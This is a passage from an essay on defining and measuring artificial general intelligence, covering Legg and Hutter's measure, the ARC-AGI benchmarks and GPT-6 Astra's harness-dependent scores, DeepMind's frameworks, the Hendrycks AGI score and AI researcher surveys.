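In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating K by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of generating a given program, so simple environments turn up more often and a plain average of the agent's rewards already includes the weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long or ignored the agent's actions. They also ran every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

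They then tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 rounds of interaction per environment, the programs ranked as the researchers expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, a program that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did relatively worse in shorter runs. Small changes to the reference machine made no real difference, which is somewhat reassuring given the problems above, but Legg and Veness admit that they have only one data point because they used a single machine.

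Hernández-Orallo and Dowe change more of Legg and Hutter's measure. They include only environments in which the agent can still affect its rewards at every point, because many computable environments give the same reward whatever the agent does and so are useless for testing. They replace K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, and they give complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter do. Their "anytime" test adapts its difficulty to the examinee. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They intend the test for machines, people, other animals and even extraterrestrials, however fast or slow they think.

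Both versions turn the formula into a procedure, but they require choices that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. It also isn't clear that the scores track what most people mean by intelligence. Legg and Veness describe a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small artificial environments and in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning, a method from 1989. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited the algorithm. If AGI had been defined as matching people on that test, this algorithm would have met the definition in 2011.

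### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. Bennett writes in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) that this definition derives from Legg and Hutter's, since both rely on Kolmogorov complexity and equate simplicity with generality.

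Chollet's definition differs in how it treats skill. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by writing rules for it or supplying enough training data. If two players reached the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they would score the same on a test of skill. Under Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, provided neither knew a similar game beforehand.

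A test based on this idea has to use tasks that nobody can practise for and that require only knowledge every examinee has. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (later renamed ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The examinee sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

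The test remained difficult for AI systems for several years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts its history. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that require several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

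Some of that improvement probably came from training data. The foundation points out that a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning, millions of times. It believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle only as numbers, wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, and the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it.

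### How an ARC-AGI-3 task works

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A game goes roughly like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. There are no instructions, and nobody says what the goal is.
2. The player has up to five keys and an undo, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.
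3. The player tries something and watches what changes. Suppose that one key moves a blue block to the right until it reaches a grey line and stops. The grey line is probably a wall.
4. The first level is easy, and finishing it gives the player an idea of what counts as winning. Later levels combine several rules, so the player has to put together what the earlier ones taught.

The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go". The designers tried to make the games different from existing video games and from each other. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public set helps little.

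The foundation hired members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can finish all of them. Many games had six or more successful players.

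The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. People who gave up don't count. The machine's score for a level is the baseline divided by the machine's number of actions, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% and a machine that takes 100 gets 1%. A machine can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A machine that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

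A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how few actions a machine takes as well as how many levels it finishes. A machine that finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. The count covers only moves in the game, not the computation or money spent on choosing them.

### GPT-6 Astra's two results

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses for commercial models. Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed at the beginning of September with a score of 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

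ARC Prize's own report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two sets of results. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only what it writes in its visible notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores and total costs (to the nearest $100) for four of Astra's six reasoning levels.

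| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. As the technology news site TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. TNW added that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a very large increase in two months.

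ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra and people took. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept track of the games in a compact notation it invented as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

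People are still much cheaper, at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost around $340 per game, if the semi-private set still had its original 55 games.

The comparison doesn't fully meet Chollet's definition because it counts only the experience a player gains during the test. Astra had already been through a vast amount of training, and outsiders cannot see what it included. The foundation tries to make earlier experience irrelevant by keeping its games new and private. It also aims to discount scores that come from training on similar games, but only "to the extent possible". Human players have years of prior experience too, some of it with video games. The result shows that Astra learns the rules of these games in remarkably few moves, but it doesn't show how much training Astra needed to do so.

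### Which system took the test?

GPT-6 Astra matches people on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter but not with the standard harness, even though the model, the games and the scoring rule are the same in both cases. A forecast that named only the model and the benchmark would have left its judges to argue about which harness counted.

There is a decent case for either result. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people playing these games don't lose every unwritten thought between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions the human players had. It is also closer to what customers use. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system would also support using it.

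When it launched the test, the foundation had said that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses. It had seen a hand-built harness raise Claude Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1%. A team at Duke University had built that harness around three other games. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who write them. Outsiders have since achieved higher scores with harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the easier public games in July, more than a month before Astra.

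OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, manages memory in general and contains no strategies for these games, and the 99.9% result comes from games that are not public. The launch paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own products. Even so, the foundation changed the rules when it began reporting both kinds of result, and it did so after a model had done far better under the new rules.

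Bennett had raised the underlying problem in 2025, as an objection to both Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's. Both definitions treat intelligence as a property of software, but a program's success also depends on what runs it and on the surroundings in which someone defines success. Bennett calls the idea that a software mind can be rated by itself "computational dualism", after Descartes. Leike and Hutter's contrived reference machines are a theoretical example of the problem, and Astra's missing 37 points are a practical one.

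Other models have since reached similar scores. In November the ARC Prize page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The page doesn't list the harness used for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either type, so these scores are only roughly comparable with Astra's 99.9%.

Some of the lower-scoring models on the page do much better on the older benchmark than on the newer one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The September version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% and 3.3%. These models have nearly mastered the grid puzzles but still cannot work out how to play a simple game, at least with the harness they had. This suggests that the puzzles are a narrower test of learning than it was natural to assume in 2019.

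### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as an AGI. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again in September, that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". By its definition, an AGI must be able to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test covers a small part of that, because it consists of video games with fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people have to learn. Failing it would be good evidence that a system is not an AGI by this definition. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a system is one, whereas in Turing's game passing was stronger evidence than failing.

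Someone might understandably accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts. After machines mastered the first set of puzzles, it produced a second, then a third in a new format, and it is now considering a successor. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers pick tasks because machines fail at them, each new version will show a wide gap between humans and machines at release. The scores below 1% in March 2026 were partly a product of that selection. They were a poor guide to how far behind the machines were, since one machine overtook the human baseline in less than six months.

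The foundation replies that the series measures whatever gap remains between machines and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". The definition of AGI has stayed the same while the tests for it changed. This reply is good but incomplete. If AGI means learning anything as efficiently as people do, a single kind of task that people learn much faster than a machine is enough to show that the machine is not AGI, so looking for such tasks is a proper way to test a claim of AGI. If the designers could no longer find anything that is easy for people and hard for machines, that would be strong evidence for AGI.

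But nobody has said how long or how hard they would have to look. Until someone does, the claim that "there is still a gap" is difficult to refute, because there may always be another test on the way. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a version of the test, so that later versions don't affect the result. Anyone who bet in March 2026 that a model would match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year has won, if the bet allowed the adapter.

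The next version may also depart from the principle behind the first three. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Few of the people tested in San Francisco could improve an AI system, so a model might fail such a test and still be able to learn everything they can, just as quickly.

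## AGI as a match for human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI's designers need only one kind of task that people learn faster than machines to refute a claim of AGI, but supporting such a claim would require listing the mental abilities people have and testing a machine on each. Google DeepMind published frameworks for doing this in 2023 and 2026. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published another in 2025, the only one of the three that gives actual models a numerical score.

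### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the framework now known as Levels of AGI. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should describe what a system can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious. They rate performance (how well a system does a task) separately from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). The table gives their levels, with examples from September 2023.

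| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
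| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Deep Blue would rank below a very simple learning program on Legg and Hutter's measure. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 4 of their framework, but only as a narrow system. They think their "Competent AGI" level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. For tasks that nearly everyone does, the median skilled adult is the median adult. But the standard is much higher than it sounds if the tasks include tax law, organic chemistry and musical composition, because a Competent AGI then has to match the median practitioner of each, which hardly any person could do.

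Morris and colleagues left the tasks to be chosen through a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to, and they did not settle how much of it a system must pass. They require Competent performance on "most" cognitive tasks in one place, but elsewhere they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that did 60% of the tasks well would meet only the first requirement. In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but nobody can use the levels to check such a verdict without a task list and a pass mark.

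Morris and colleagues' framework rates systems on what they could do, whether or not anyone deploys them. This keeps the definition of AGI from depending on laws and company policy, but a system can perform differently in a test than in use. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write good prompts for it.

Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 4 the AI serves, in turn, as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, and an expert that leads while people give guidance. At Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people don't have to use them. Using an Exceptional AGI only to check spelling would not change its rating.

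### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework shares several contributors with the earlier one, supply a list of what to test. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

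Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, vary in format and difficulty, and target particular abilities. An independent party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults does the same tasks.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results form its cognitive profile.

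There is no overall score. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They don't specify which of these profiles would be an AGI.

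Being above the median in all ten faculties is harder than being above average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it must be below half.

Burnell and colleagues had not yet carried out the procedure when they published it in March 2026. Their sample profiles describe imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

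### The Hendrycks score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd sees this work as building on *Levels of AGI* by replacing a vague "wide range" of tasks with a list of ten abilities.

The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed it by giving many mental tests to many people and seeing which scores rose and fell together, a method called factor analysis. For example, if people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at picturing folded paper, but neither skill predicts their vocabulary as well, that suggests a visual ability separate from verbal knowledge. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities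 such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-wrote the definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. The table shows how they divide each domain's points, an example task, and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

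| Domain | Points available | Example of a requirement | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | The top grade in two science exams for American high-school students | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, usage 3 | 4 out of 6 for essays in a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Over 95% on a set of arithmetic word problems | 4 | 10 |
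| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | The 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations 2 | Answering questions about a film of up to three hours | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 | Recalling a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
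| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | Inventing answers to under 5% of factual questions, without a search tool | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Over 80% on each of five tests, one of them on reading clocks | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Transcribing noisy speech as accurately as people do | 0 | 6 |
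| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | Doing sums as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals are simple sums. For example, GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning consist of 2 for deduction, 2 out of a possible 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 0 for adaptation.

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. A zero doesn't always mean that a system lacks an ability entirely. GPT-5 got 0 of the 2 points for visual reasoning, which require proficiency in every kind of visual reasoning on the list. Similarly, a system gets 2 points for mastering one of the five perception tasks and 4 for mastering all five, so mastering four is worth no more than mastering one.

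GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from processing or producing images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. GPT-5 lost 7 points for slowness and 4 for inventing facts.

The score for each domain is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 could not have raised its overall score. Success on ARC-AGI-3 could not have raised it much either. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that test to adaptation, which is worth one point, and even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%.

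No full score for a 2026 model seems to have been published. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Nvidia's chief executive announced in September that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus, who helped write the definition, objected that the announcement came with no definition or evidence. According to Forrester, Marcus then argued from a different list of ten requirements he had drawn up for a bet.

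At least one clear forecast uses the score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, another co-author, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast. The forecast has no named judge. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test as a collection of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and they accept that graders may reach different scores. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a system had scored 94 or 95. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep their two sets of Raven's matrices private, so outsiders would need to find their own.

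### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. The table shows both scores, recalculated from the published results for the ten domains.

| How to combine the ten domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27% | 57% |
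| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| The three memory domains count double | 25% | 50% |
| Half the total weight on mathematics | 33% | 76% |
| Half the total weight on memory storage | 15% | 32% |
| The lowest domain decides | 0% | 0% |

The rows that give one domain half the weight are deliberately extreme, but equal weights are also a choice, because they depend on how someone divides abilities into domains. Memory accounts for three of the ten domains here but only one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. Combining the three memory domains into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would give GPT-5 a score of 65%. CHC theory doesn't determine the boundaries either, since Hendrycks and colleagues merged several of its broad abilities related to speed into one domain.

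GPT-5 is not an AGI by this definition under any weighting that gives every domain some weight, because a system then needs full marks in all ten domains to reach 100%. The weights do matter when someone uses the score to measure how far AI is from AGI, as Khoja and Hiscott do in describing AI as already halfway there, with mostly ordinary research and engineering left to do. They also matter for any threshold below 100%. With equal weights, a system that is perfect except for having no memory storage scores 90% and misses Khoja's threshold of 95%. If memory storage were worth 5 points and the other domains shared the rest, the same system would score exactly 95%.

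Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about that system. They compare it to a person with amnesia and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose performance is limited by its weakest part, and this comparison is a reason not to use an average at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes up this objection. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that depend on a number p:

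> AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average result for all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati worked from an earlier version of the results, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.)

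Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati first replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean on the final results is 15% if that number is a millionth of full marks, but 39% if it is a hundredth. Neither value comes from a measurement, and the zero being replaced means only that GPT-5 earned no points for memory storage.

Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is much closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things and OpenAI's newer models have since nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2.

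Fourati's objection to the ordinary average is stronger than the case for this replacement. If a new version of GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 points for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump to 54%, whatever number had stood in for its earlier score of zero. If a lack of memory does cripple a system, the larger jump describes the improvement better.

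Requiring a minimum score in every domain is simpler. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels of this kind, in which a system must reach a threshold in every family of abilities, judged by its worst result in each family. Such a rule suits a yes-or-no question but shows progress poorly. If the lowest domain sets the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. The thresholds also need to be justified, since the paper's "AGI" level requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which is much more than matching a person.

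### Do human abilities describe machines?

Researchers identified the CHC abilities through factor analysis of people's test results. People's abilities tend to go together, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person. For example, someone who is excellent at mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, and nobody needs to check. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none in memory storage, which suggests that these abilities are not connected in GPT-5 as they are in people.

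Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They doubt that on-the-spot reasoning must predict performance on other mental tests as strongly in machines as it does in people, which is partly why they give it only ten points. In conceding this, they give up much of the theory's account of general intelligence and keep its categories as a checklist.

A checklist can work even if its domains are unrelated, but each test has to represent its own domain. Two good exam results earn a model full marks for science, but they are weaker evidence for a model than for a student, because the model may have seen the questions during training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones, and they usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the graders' judgement.

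Some evidence suggests that AI systems have a general factor of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, who found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This doesn't show that the categories used for human abilities are the right ones for describing what an individual model lacks.

Both DeepMind teams see limits to using human cognition as a standard for AI. Morris and colleagues warn that psychological tests may lack construct validity when given to machines. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI has abilities people lack. They still start from human cognition because people are the only available example of general intelligence.

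### Can tools stand in for memory?

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage partly because of the test's rules. The tester has to present the information in one session and ask about it in a new one, with external tools such as internet search switched off. The post *a bad definition of agi* complains that these rules guaranteed the zero. It also accepts that some AGIs could score 100% but rejects the claim that all of them would, since an AGI might do everything a person does by using its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses.

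Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. A model can keep a whole project in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. It can also look up facts, but that is different from learning from experience. *Continual Learning* similarly argues that a model that reads and writes its own external notes would have much of what CHC theory calls storage, but would still not be learning from its experiences in a way that changes how it handles new ones.

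This is a good argument against treating a search engine as a memory. It is less convincing as a reason for a score of zero, because the requirements in this domain mostly test recall, such as reproducing a phone number, remembering a story, and applying a user's preferences a week later. People also write phone numbers down, and a system that keeps good notes could meet many of these requirements, possibly better than most people.

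The rules leave it unclear whether such notes are allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a built-in module that continually adjusts the model to take in new experience. They exclude external tools from the memory tests but allow search in the current affairs test, since a model cannot otherwise know about events after its training. A notebook built into a product falls between a module and a tool, and up to ten points depend on how a grader classifies it. Burnell and colleagues would test the product, like any other system, with its built-in tools, but they accept that individual tests may need restrictions. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 raised much the same question.

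### Which adult, and does the body count?

The three frameworks use different people as the standard. Morris and colleagues compare a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, and Burnell and colleagues with a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult and reject a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge of educated people.

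Their pass marks are more demanding than that suggests. A perfect score requires competition-level algebra, university-level calculus, a top-10% score on Raven's matrices and a good sense of rhythm. Most graduates would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree.

"A Definition of AGI" doesn't report how a sample of real adults scores on the whole test, and Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Without those scores, a machine's total is hard to interpret. If the typical graduate scored 80, a machine that scored 85 would outperform most graduates but apparently still be 15 points short of AGI.

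The post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to definitions that nearly everyone would fail, since people are the standard examples of general intelligence. It suggests using "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory or perception. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would rule it out as strong AGI but not as weak AGI.

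All three frameworks give physical skill little or no place. Morris and colleagues observe that robots lag behind other AI and that most definitions concern cognitive tasks. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI, though a machine may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This seems fair, since a paralysed person can be highly intelligent.

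The same reasoning would apply to sight and hearing, yet they account for at least 20 of the 100 points. A blind professor would lose nearly all the points for visual processing and several for working memory. Burnell and colleagues write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The boundary between cognitive and physical skill is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, although the mouse can be virtual, and Burnell and colleagues include control of a robotic body among the abilities in their taxonomy.

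Because the definition leaves out physical abilities, a system could score 100% and still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It might also be too expensive to employ. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human help and produce much more advanced systems. They stress that some of the most consequential kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, so predicting a 95% score does not mean predicting mass unemployment or self-improving machines.

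## Definitions written for surveys, forecasting questions and bets

The DeepMind teams and Hendrycks and colleagues were working out what to measure, and their definitions did not have to produce a date. Definitions meant to produce dates have other constraints. A survey question has to be short enough for a busy researcher to understand quickly. A forecasting question or a bet also needs rules that both sides, including the one about to lose, will still accept years later.

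### Every task and every occupation

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, has also led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the third. It had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey used two definitions of the point at which machines outdo people at everything:

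- **High-level machine intelligence:** "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour:** "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people.

Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction for respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

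If occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do every job, so full automation of labour cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of full automation was 69 years later than the year they gave for high-level machine intelligence. The table gives both years.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
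|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years from the time of the survey. That survey had 352 respondents, 21% of the researchers its organisers contacted.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates for the two definitions are much closer at 10%, which the average reaches in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

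Even with a single definition, the form of the question greatly affects the answers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, and the much-quoted 2047 is a compromise between them. A larger sample would not have removed the gap, because it comes from how the question was asked.

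Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they offer several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or have answered about adoption even though they were told not to.

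The first explanation seems too weak to account for 69 years, since respondents would have had to expect a very long disruption. The others are more plausible, and they suggest that people respond to what they imagine when they read a definition as much as to its wording. "Every task" may make them think of a list of benchmarks, and "every occupation" of a surgeon at work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computer and mathematical work, which is close to most respondents' own work.

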